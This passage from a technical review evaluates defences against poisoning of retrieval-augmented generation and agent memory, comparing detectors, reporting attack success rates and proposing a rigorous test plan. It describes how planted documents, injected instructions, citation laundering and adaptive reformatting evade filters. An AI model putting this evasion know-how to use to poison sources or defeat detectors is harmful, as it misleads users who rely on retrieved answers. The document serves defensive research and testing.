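- an embedding far from those of the other retrieved documents.

The agent flags an answer if T is below 0.5. If F is 0.8, C is 0.7 and P is 0.9, then T = 0.32 + 0.245 + 0.025 = 0.59, and the answer passes even though the poison signals strongly indicate an attack. P has a weight of only 0.25, so high values of F and C can outweigh it.

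Giri and colleagues therefore add a dampener. If P is above 0.70, they multiply T by

d = 1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.70) / 0.30.

With P = 0.9, d is 0.733 and T falls from 0.59 to 0.43, so the agent flags the answer. But if F and C were both 1, T would still be about 0.57 after the dampener. The agent would then flag the answer only if P were above about 0.96.

A successful attack can also raise F and C, which together make up 75% of the index. An answer copied from a planted document is strongly supported by it, which raises F, and planted documents that agree with one another raise C. The tests altered only the one document that matched each question, so they don't show how the index would respond to five planted texts that support each other.

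### What did combining the signals achieve?

The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. Giri and colleagues asked 50 questions with clean documents, then the same 50 after altering 30% of the documents. Each run of the test included both sets, so it had 15 poisoned cases and 85 clean ones. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers.

| Change to the document | Poisoned cases caught | 95% confidence interval |
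|---|---|---|
| An added instruction | 15 of 15 (100%) | 80–100% |
| An added contradiction | 8 of 15 (53%) | 30–75% |
| False qualifiers or hedges | 3 of 15 (20%) | 7–45% |
| A swapped name or number | 0 of 15 (0%) | 0–20% |
| A mixture of all four | 6 of 15 (40%) | 20–64% |

The agent reliably catches inserted instructions because its word rules are designed to detect them and because an added instruction tends to contradict the rest of the document. The researchers generated these instructions by fixed rules, so an attacker who worded them differently might evade detection more often. A swapped name leaves the rest of the document unchanged, and none of the signals shows which name is right. The average P was about 0.99 for the instructions and 0.32 for the swaps.

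Accuracy is not a helpful measure here. The agent classified 91% of the mixed cases correctly, but a system that trusted every answer would have scored 85%.

Giri and colleagues recalculated the mixed results with different parts of the index.

| Signals used | Poisoned cases caught | Clean cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (F) alone | 0 of 15 | 1 of 85 |
| F and C | 2 of 15 | 3 of 85 |
| Poison signals (P) alone | 8 of 15 | 2 of 85 |
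| F, C and P | 2 of 15 | 0 of 85 |
| F, C and P, with the dampener | 6 of 15 | 0 of 85 |

Entailment alone caught no poisoned cases, which fits the earlier finding that a support check passes an answer faithful to a false source. The poison signals alone caught 53%, more than the full index with its dampener (40%). Combining the signals removed two false alarms and lost two detections (counts calculated from the paper's percentages), which is far too small a difference to show that the combination is better. An operator who cared more about catching attacks than about avoiding false alarms would have good reason to use the poison signals alone.

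Repeating the mixed test five times gave almost the same results each time, so randomness in the written answers matters little. The repeats don't make up for the small sample, though, because they all used the same poisoned documents.

The agent did worse with other models and other text. Qwen 3.5 35B writes more hedged answers, and phrases such as "Based on the provided context" lower the entailment score even when the answer is correct. With this model, the agent flagged 21 to 23 of the 85 clean cases. The best threshold was 0.71 for Llama, 0.58 for Mistral 7B and 0.43 for Qwen, so an operator would have to reset the threshold after changing the answering model.

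On FEVER, a set of short factual claims with verdicts, the agent classified 73% of cases correctly, which is 12 points worse than trusting every case. The average Trust Index of clean and poisoned cases differed by only 0.035, compared with 0.225 on TruthfulQA, so a new threshold could hardly separate the two groups.

Giri and colleagues also tried the agent on 40 rules for writing secure software. It again caught every added instruction. This time it caught 58% of the swapped names and numbers, but only 29% of its flags in that test were correct. It caught none of the added contradictions or false qualifiers. The checks took about 15 seconds per answer on an ordinary processor, roughly 17 times as long as the rest of the system.

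### Cascades: TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG

Several other systems detect planted texts by their similarity to one another. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues) does this in the first stage of a cascade. It splits the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings and removes a group if its members are unusually similar, both in meaning and in shared word sequences. The shared-wording test protects a legitimate passage that has been grouped with a planted one.

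In the second stage, the answering model writes down information from its training that is relevant to the question. It then sorts this text and the remaining passages into consistent groups, discards what looks false or irrelevant, and answers from either its training or the retrieved evidence.

The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B. A poisoning rate of 20% means that one of the five retrieved documents was planted.

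| Poisoning rate | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% |

The first stage almost never finds a single planted document, because the document has no near-copies to be grouped with. The first stage's F1 score for detecting planted texts was 3.1% at the 20% rate and 84.9% at the 40% rate. The second stage made up for most of this shortfall. The first stage detects documents that resemble each other and the second detects statements that conflict, so the two are less likely to miss the same attack.

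However, the second stage depends heavily on the model's memory. Without any documents, this model answered 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly, but only 38% of the HotpotQA items. On HotpotQA, a single planted document still succeeded 18% of the time against both stages. Like any check against a model's memory, the second stage would help little with questions about recent events or a company's internal affairs.

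Zhou and colleagues also considered perplexity but found that the scores of clean and planted texts overlapped too much. They report that TrustRAG's first stage kept 85–92% of clean passages. When Cheng and colleagues ran TrustRAG against PoisonedRAG, it wrongly flagged 55–69% of clean texts. The two groups may have set it up differently, which is a reason to be cautious about any comparison where researchers test a rival's method.

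*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the "all" rule to lose fewer clean passages, removing a document only if both of its filters flag it. The first filter flags documents that lie very close to the centre of a cluster. (The published formula reverses this condition, so it selects documents far from the centre.) The second has a language model extract the names in a document and the relations between them, then compare the result with those of ten documents that people have checked. A later stage checks the remaining documents against the question, each other and the model's internal knowledge.

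The later stage is important because the "all" rule lets many planted documents through. In a test with Mistral-12B on HotpotQA at the highest poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 8% of the time against the full system. Removing the two filters raised the success rate to 25%, while removing the later stage, which left only the filters, raised it to 56%.

### A trained classifier: FilterRAG

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a simple filter and a trained version of it. FilterRAG has a small language model answer the question from one passage at a time. It then calculates how densely the passage is packed with words from the question and that answer:

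density = occurrences of matching words / number of different words in the passage

FilterRAG counts words as matching if their meanings are similar enough, and it removes passages with a density of 0.2 or more. A planted text often has a high density because it has to resemble the question and state the false answer.

A short, direct and true passage can score high for the same reason. For example, the passage "The lighthouse was built in 1874" answers the question "When was the lighthouse built?" Five of its six words match the question or the answer, so its density is 0.83 and FilterRAG would remove it.

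The trained version, ML-FilterRAG, gives a classifier four features: this density, the number of matching words, the passage's perplexity, and the probability that the small model assigns to its own answer. A classifier can learn, for example, that high density is suspicious only at certain perplexities.

Edemacu and colleagues tested both versions against PoisonedRAG. The search always returned two planted and two clean passages, and GPT-3.5 answered from the two that ranked highest after filtering.

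| Set | Attack success: no defence | FilterRAG | ML-FilterRAG | Correct answers: no attack | FilterRAG | ML-FilterRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 94% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 91.3% | 88.1% | 90.3% |
| MS-MARCO | 82% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 85.9% | 82.0% | 85.1% |
| Natural Questions | 88% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |

Both versions stopped most attacks. Some of the remaining "successes" were ordinary mistakes, since the model gave the attacker's answer to 1–8% of the questions even with clean documents. The classifier's main advantage was losing fewer correct answers. The experiments don't show how much perplexity contributed to this, because none tested the classifier without it.

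The test also favoured the classifier, because it was trained on the same kind of attack that it later had to detect. Edemacu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write extra planted texts in the style of PoisonedRAG, then drew the training examples from a mix of these and the originals. They acknowledge that they tried no other kind of attack.

The column for clean documents also casts doubt on RAGuard's results. Without an attack, GPT-3.5 answered 83–91% of the questions correctly here. Cheng and colleagues report 99.8–100%, also without an attack, using the same model, search component and target questions. They used five passages rather than two, but that is unlikely to explain near-perfect accuracy.

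### Judging documents as a group

A detector can also evaluate a whole set of documents together instead of scoring each one. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) draw a graph in which each document is a point and a line connects any two that contradict each other. They then look for the largest set of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. Among competing sets, the method favours documents that rank higher in the search results, on the grounds that search engine developers have spent decades countering manipulation.

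If three retrieved pages date the lighthouse to 1874 and two date it to 1847, each of the three contradicts each of the two. The largest set without contradictions is the three pages with the true date, so the system discards the other two. If the attacker had planted three of the five pages, the largest set would be the false one. Shen and colleagues' proof that their method is robust holds only if the attacker controls a limited part of the results.

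*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested ReliabilityRAG with GPT-4o and ten retrieved passages. With three planted passages, ReliabilityRAG lowered the attack success rate from 22–32% to 14–20% across three question sets. With five planted passages, half of the total, the rate was 37–46% with the defence and 23–40% without it, and the defence made attacks more successful on two of the three sets. These figures come from a competitor, but the result is expected of a method that relies on most of the passages being genuine.

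GuardRAG, Jiao and colleagues' own system, treats close agreement as suspicious. It retrieves ten passages, deletes near-identical copies and groups the rest by meaning. For each group of at least three passages, it multiplies three numbers:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(number of passages + 1) × 1 / (average distance from the group's centre)

GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score. Because it multiplies factors instead of using a weighted sum like the Trust Index, one very low factor can keep the whole score low. A large group of loosely related passages therefore gets a low score even if all of them are relevant. If only one group is large enough, though, GuardRAG removes it whatever its score. Two planted passages can't form a group of three without a legitimate one, so GuardRAG may miss a small attack.

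With five planted passages per question, GuardRAG reduced the attack's average success rate across six models to 0.8–8% for the basic version of PoisonedRAG, depending on the question set, and to 5.7–16.2% for the version that optimises its wording for retrieval. When an attacker used feedback from the defence to choose passages that were less alike, GuardRAG removed only 72% of the planted passages, and the attack succeeded on 23% of questions, down from 77% with no defence.

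Honest sources can also agree closely. When Jiao and colleagues filled the results with paraphrases of correct passages, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the clean text, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. News sites rewriting the same agency report could cause the same problem. ReliabilityRAG would keep such a group because its members don't contradict each other, whereas GuardRAG treats their close agreement as a reason to remove them.

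### Would perplexity and citation support work well together?

None of these systems combines perplexity with a check of each claim against its cited source. RAGuard and ML-FilterRAG use perplexity but do not check citations. The Evaluation Agent measures how well everything retrieved supports the answer as a whole, so it would not detect a true claim with the wrong citation.

Perplexity filtering and citation-support checking could complement each other, since the first catches strange wording and the second catches false citations. But both miss a fluent planted page that the answer repeats and cites correctly. Their misses overlap almost completely for that attack, so multiplying their miss rates would make the pair look much safer than it is.

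Combining detectors would also produce more false alarms. In earlier examples, a perplexity filter removed a clean passage from 41% of questions, and a support check flagged 37% of fully supported answers. If these errors are independent, 63% of fully supported answers would lose a clean passage, be wrongly flagged, or both.

An operator could reduce this by running the support check only on answers that used a high-perplexity passage. This cascade would be a form of the "all" rule. It would save computation and avoid many false alarms, but answers based on fluent planted documents would skip the support check, including answers that attribute a false claim to a trusted source.

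## How should a combined defence be tested?

Several of the defences described so far did well in their developers' tests but much worse when other researchers changed the attack or the settings. Researchers testing a perplexity filter combined with a support check should therefore try hard to make the combination fail.

### An attacker who knows the defence

The simplest test replays stored attacks, written before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and adjusts the text to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences for language models, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences, which change how the prompt presents trusted text, had stopped about 99% of a benchmark's stored attacks, but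 adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues mostly adapted existing methods, including automated search, reinforcement learning and a public competition with over 500 participants. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. They tested jailbreaks (requests that get a model to break its own rules) and injected instructions, so the 90% figure is not an estimate for false facts in retrieved documents. Stored attacks are a weak test there too, however.

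Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, found the same problem in their own three-layer defence for RAG. The defence screens documents as they enter the collection, ranks the retrieved ones by trust, and compares the answers of three language models from different companies. It cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 1% against the original PoisonedRAG texts. When the researchers changed only the formatting of the planted documents, the first layer missed all 500 and the other two did not compensate. The attack then succeeded on 62% of questions with the defence and 56% without it.

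Reformatting the attack to evade the first layer weakened it on an undefended system, from 79% to 56%. A tester needs this undefended result for every version of an attack, because anyone who compared the 62% with the original 79% would wrongly conclude that the defence still helped.

Adaptive attacks don't always regain their full success rate. When Qian added a reranker, SilentRetrieval's success rate fell from 57.5% to 46.8%, and optimising the attack against the reranker raised it only to 51.2%. Qian's strongest combination of defences lowered the rate to 21.3%, but it wasn't tested against an adaptive attack, so that figure is probably too optimistic.

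When a perplexity filter is tested with a support check, the attacker should know the scoring model, the window length, both thresholds, the support checker and the rule that combines the results. The attacker should also be able to revise a text after seeing its scores. Knowing the defence helps the attacker with false citations too. Guo's adaptive attacker raised the laundering rate from 13% to 21%.

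### More than one kind of attack

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks worked well on the standard sets but much less well on the expanded ones. More elaborate RAG designs, including ones that search repeatedly or hold a conversation, remained vulnerable.

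Qian's results also suggest that tests on small collections overstate the danger. With one planted document per question, SilentRetrieval's success rate fell from 59.8% in a collection of 100,000 passages to 41.5% in one of 21 million. PoisonedRAG, with five planted texts per question, had shown little or no drop in success rate at that size. Some tests use far smaller collections. For its Natural Questions experiments, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages alongside 100 planted ones, so nearly half the collection was false.

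The choice of attack can also reverse the ranking of defences. Qian measured the share of planted documents that four detectors caught.

| Detector | Zhong and colleagues' token swaps | PoisonedRAG | GASLITE | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit of 50 | 94.2% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 as a filter | 89.3% | 71.4% | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| Distance from clean embeddings | 72.4% | 58.9% | 38.4% | 31.6% |
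| Trained detector in the style of RAGuard | 67.8% | 52.3% | 41.7% | 34.2% |

Of the four detectors, the perplexity filter is the best against token swaps and the worst against the two fluent attacks. The comparison doesn't include false-positive rates for the other three, so their advantage on fluent text may partly come from flagging more passages overall, including clean ones.

The number of planted texts also affects test results. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested two detectors that look for unusual patterns in retrieval scores. With one planted text per question on HotpotQA, each detector caught 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer. With five, neither caught any of the 96 such responses. A single planted text probably stands out because it scores much higher than the genuine passages, while five planted texts score about the same as one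 another. TrustRAG's first filter has the opposite weakness and misses single planted texts, so a test that doesn't vary the number can favour either design.

### Alarms are not answers

Detecting a planted text is useful only if the text would have done harm, which a detection score doesn't measure. Lu and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG, limited to one planted document per question, on Natural Questions. The planted document ranked first for 90% of questions, but the attack changed only 32% of Llama 3 8B's answers. With their own attack, ToxicRAG, the planted document ranked first for only 47% of questions, but 88% of answers changed. A detector that caught every PoisonedRAG document in this test would have had 100% recall, but it would have prevented a false answer in only 32% of cases.

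Dahal and Xiong therefore run every question four times: with and without planted texts, and with and without the defence. This reveals changes that a single attack success rate hides. The net benefit of a defence is

N = P − J

where P is the share of all questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer, and J is the share on which the attacker's answer appears only with the defence. With one planted text on HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 of 100 questions and introduced it on 20 others, so N was zero.

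The two runs without planted texts are just as important. In the undefended run, 17 of the 100 answers still contained the attacker's chosen answer, so a tester who blamed every such answer on the attack would overstate its effect. Running the defence on clean documents shows how many correct answers it loses.

Tests should also report response time. Qian's combined defence lowered SilentRetrieval's success rate from 57.5% to 25.6%, but the system took six times as long to answer. Retrieving more passages lowered the rate further, to 21.3%, but raised the response time to 11 times the original.

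### What counts as a successful attack?

Many studies use substring matching, which counts an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. *DenialRAG* (2026) still uses it. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it also counts answers that mention the falsehood in order to reject it. Researchers can instead use a language model to judge whether the answer endorses the falsehood.

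Zou and colleagues reported a 97% success rate for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, using five planted texts and substring matching. Qian measured 48.2% with one planted text and a model judge. Substring matching gave 64.3% on the same answers, so the scoring rule accounts for about 16 points of the 49-point difference. The remaining 33 come from other changes, such as fewer planted texts, a different answering model and different target answers. Lu and colleagues, who also used one planted text and a model judge, got between 22% and 46%, depending on the question set and model.

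The scoring method can change which defence looks best. The table shows Dahal and Xiong's results for 100 questions from each set, with one planted text per question. KeywordAgg answers from each passage separately, then combines the keywords.

| Set and defence | Attacker's answer appears | Judge finds that the answer endorses it |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, no defence | 60 | 35 |
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 60 | 11 |
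| Natural Questions, KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 |
| Natural Questions, TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

When answers are scored by substring matching, TrustRAG has no effect on HotpotQA and does slightly worse than KeywordAgg on Natural Questions. When the judge scores them, TrustRAG does clearly better in both comparisons. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 HotpotQA answers that had changed under TrustRAG. They confirmed 16 of the 20 apparent improvements but only six of the 20 apparent failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

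By the judge's assessment, one simple defence, an added instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence, raised endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions.

In a blind check of 95 answers, the model judge marked 26 as uncertain and agreed with human labels on 64 of the other 69. A tester can calculate totals with and without the uncertain answers. On HotpotQA, the judge was uncertain about ten of TrustRAG's answers, so TrustRAG's total could be as high as 21, which is still below the 35 without a defence.

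Uncertainty was a bigger problem on clean questions, where the judge could not decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 HotpotQA answers were correct. These results therefore don't show whether TrustRAG stops falsehoods without losing useful answers.

### A screening system that accepted every false memory

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (August 2026) tested Aegis, a memory system for AI agents made by Karunanidhi's own company. Such a system stores past exchanges and retrieves those that match a new question, much as RAG retrieves documents. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. For each question, Karunanidhi added three false exchanges, which together made up about 1.2% of the stored text. A language model wrote the exchanges in one attempt, using ordinary sentences that contained no instructions.

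Aegis screens everything it stores for malformed input, passwords and injected instructions, and has a language model inspect text from untrusted sources. It rejected none of the 360 false memories, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The same screening caught 83.2% of a set of indirect prompt injections. Karunanidhi argues that better screening would not help, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one. A defence's recall on injected instructions therefore doesn't show how well it handles false facts.

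The paper's abstract pairs that 83.2% recall with a false-positive rate of 1.5% on harmless text containing suspicious words, but according to the detailed results, the two figures come from different versions of the system. The version with the language model had 83.2% recall and a 3.5% false-positive rate, while the version without it had 62.0% and 1.5%. Both false-positive rates are far below the 42.8% of two existing detectors on the same text. A test should still report recall and false positives for the same version at the same threshold.

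Since screening had failed, Karunanidhi tried ranking memories from untrusted sources lower. The standard setting made no measurable difference, but a stronger one raised accuracy under attack from 30% to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then ran a test with no attack, in which the correct evidence came from an untrusted source. The stronger setting reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%, because none of the correct evidence reached the answering model. An attack success rate could not have revealed this failure. The attacker in this study did not adapt, and one that did might do more damage.

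### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are poisoned and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean answers, which is 4,995. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are real.

| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
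|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Even perfect recall would raise the share of real alarms to only 2.0% at a 5% false-positive rate. Either the false-positive rate must fall, or the response to an alarm must use few enough resources to repeat for thousands of clean answers.

Many tests use equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, which obscures how many of a detector's alarms would be false when poisoning is rare. *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses such a balanced test for D-SCAN, which detects poisoning from how a model distributes its attention across documents. D-SCAN's F1 score on one question set is 0.86, compared with 0.67 for a detector that flags everything. If its precision and recall are both 0.86, its false-positive rate is 14%. With one poisoned answer in 1,000, only about 0.6% of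 its alarms would then be real.

Some studies don't measure false positives. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (Levi, 2026) reports that a detector missed 486 of 2,496 poisoned cases, a recall of 81%. Levi had too few clean examples to measure false positives and leaves that to future work. Without a false-positive rate, the recall can't show whether the detector is useful, because flagging 81% of all cases at random would achieve the same recall.

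### Setting the thresholds

The tester should set thresholds on one group of clean questions and measure the false-positive rate on another. If the tester uses the same questions for both, the measured rate will match the target by design and may not hold for new questions. Dahal and Xiong used 500 clean questions to set a 1% false-positive rate and kept another 200 for testing.

Even 500 clean questions can only roughly set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, because only about five scores lie above it. Depending on the sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean questions, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean questions without a false alarm.

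Changing the collection or a model can make an old threshold wrong. Qian set the perplexity limit of 50 on Natural Questions and reused it on MS-MARCO, where clean text scored slightly higher on average (30.2 compared with 28.4). If the scores vary in proportion to their mean, the limit would flag about 7% of clean MS-MARCO passages instead of just under 5%. The difference would probably be larger for a company's tables and manuals. Switching the scoring model to Llama-2-7B would instead cause fewer clean passages to be flagged, since it gives the clean Natural Questions passages an average of only 22.7.

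The support check's threshold needs the same care. The Evaluation Agent's best threshold ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending on which model wrote the answers. Mohanty and colleagues found similar variation between collections. On three collections, the later layers of their defence worked until planted passages made up 21%, 25% and 56% of those retrieved. The team had expected these layers to work as long as the share was below half.

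### How many questions are enough?

A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely a test has measured a rate. The method that produces it captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With an observed rate p, n questions and z = 1.96, it runs from

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If an attack succeeds on 10 of 100 questions, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its success rate is 5.5% to 17.4%. If it succeeds on 100 of 1,000, the interval narrows to 8.3% to 12.0%.

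Many published differences are too small to distinguish from chance with the number of questions tested. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues report a success rate of 88% for ToxicRAG and 83% for the best rival attack. Each figure comes from one run of 100 questions, and the confidence intervals, 80–93% and 74–89%, overlap. In a separate experiment with apparently the same settings, ToxicRAG's rate was 71%. This 17-point gap is larger than chance would normally produce between samples of 100, so something else probably differed between the runs. The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully control which questions each run used.

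Testing every defence on the same questions makes comparisons more precise, because the tester can look only at the questions whose outcome changed. McNemar's test checks whether significantly more of these changes go one way than the other. The questions must also be independent. Dahal and Xiong's questions shared planted texts in groups of ten, so they calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole groups. Treating all 100 questions as independent could have made the results look more certain than they were.

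### Removing each part in turn

One part of a combined defence may account for all of its success. Levi's detector flags a case if any of three signals is unusual. Together the signals caught 2,010 cases, but one of them, a measure of the model's uncertainty, caught all 2,010 by itself, so the other two could only add false alarms.

Karunanidhi similarly found that Aegis, without its language model, caught 155 of 250 indirect prompt injections, but its rules for detecting injections caught none of them. The part that looks for passwords and other secrets caught all 155.

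The most useful part of a defence can also vary between question sets. Ren and colleagues conclude that D-SCAN depends mainly on attention to whole documents. On one set, removing that signal lowered the AUC the most, from 0.93 to 0.81. On HotpotQA, however, removing the signal for individual tokens lowered it more (from 0.83 to 0.75) than removing the document signal did (from 0.83 to 0.80).

### A test plan for a perplexity filter and a support check

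1. Choose the answering model, the collection and the rule for combining the two results. Decide in advance how much accuracy on clean questions the defence may cost.
2. Set both thresholds on clean questions, then measure false alarms on separate ones. Include tables, short texts and loose paraphrases, which often cause false alarms.
3. Prepare four kinds of attack: text from a token search, fluent false text, injected instructions and citation laundering. Test each with one, two and five planted texts per question.
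4. Run every question with and without planted texts in the four configurations below.
5. Let an adaptive attacker work against each defended configuration separately, and report how many attempts and how much computing time the attacker had. Run the resulting texts on the undefended system as well.
6. For each question, record whether the answer endorses the falsehood, whether it is correct, whether the system refused, how many valid citations the defence removed, and the delay and cost. Have people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts without knowing which configuration produced them.
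7. Report differences between configurations with confidence intervals, and calculate what share of alarms would be real at a plausible rate of attack.

| Configuration | What it shows |
|---|---|
| No defence | How strong the attack is and how accurate the system normally is |
| Perplexity filter only | What the combination loses without the support check |
| Support check only | What the combination loses without the perplexity filter |
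| Both | Whether the combination is better than its best part |

The test should also include a control that removes as many passages as the perplexity filter does, but picks them at random, which takes little extra work. Random removal also eliminates some planted passages, so the perplexity filter should get credit only for what it achieves beyond that.

Both defences miss a fluent false page that the answer cites correctly, so it would be suspicious if combining them appeared to stop that attack. The tester should first check whether the system has started refusing more questions.
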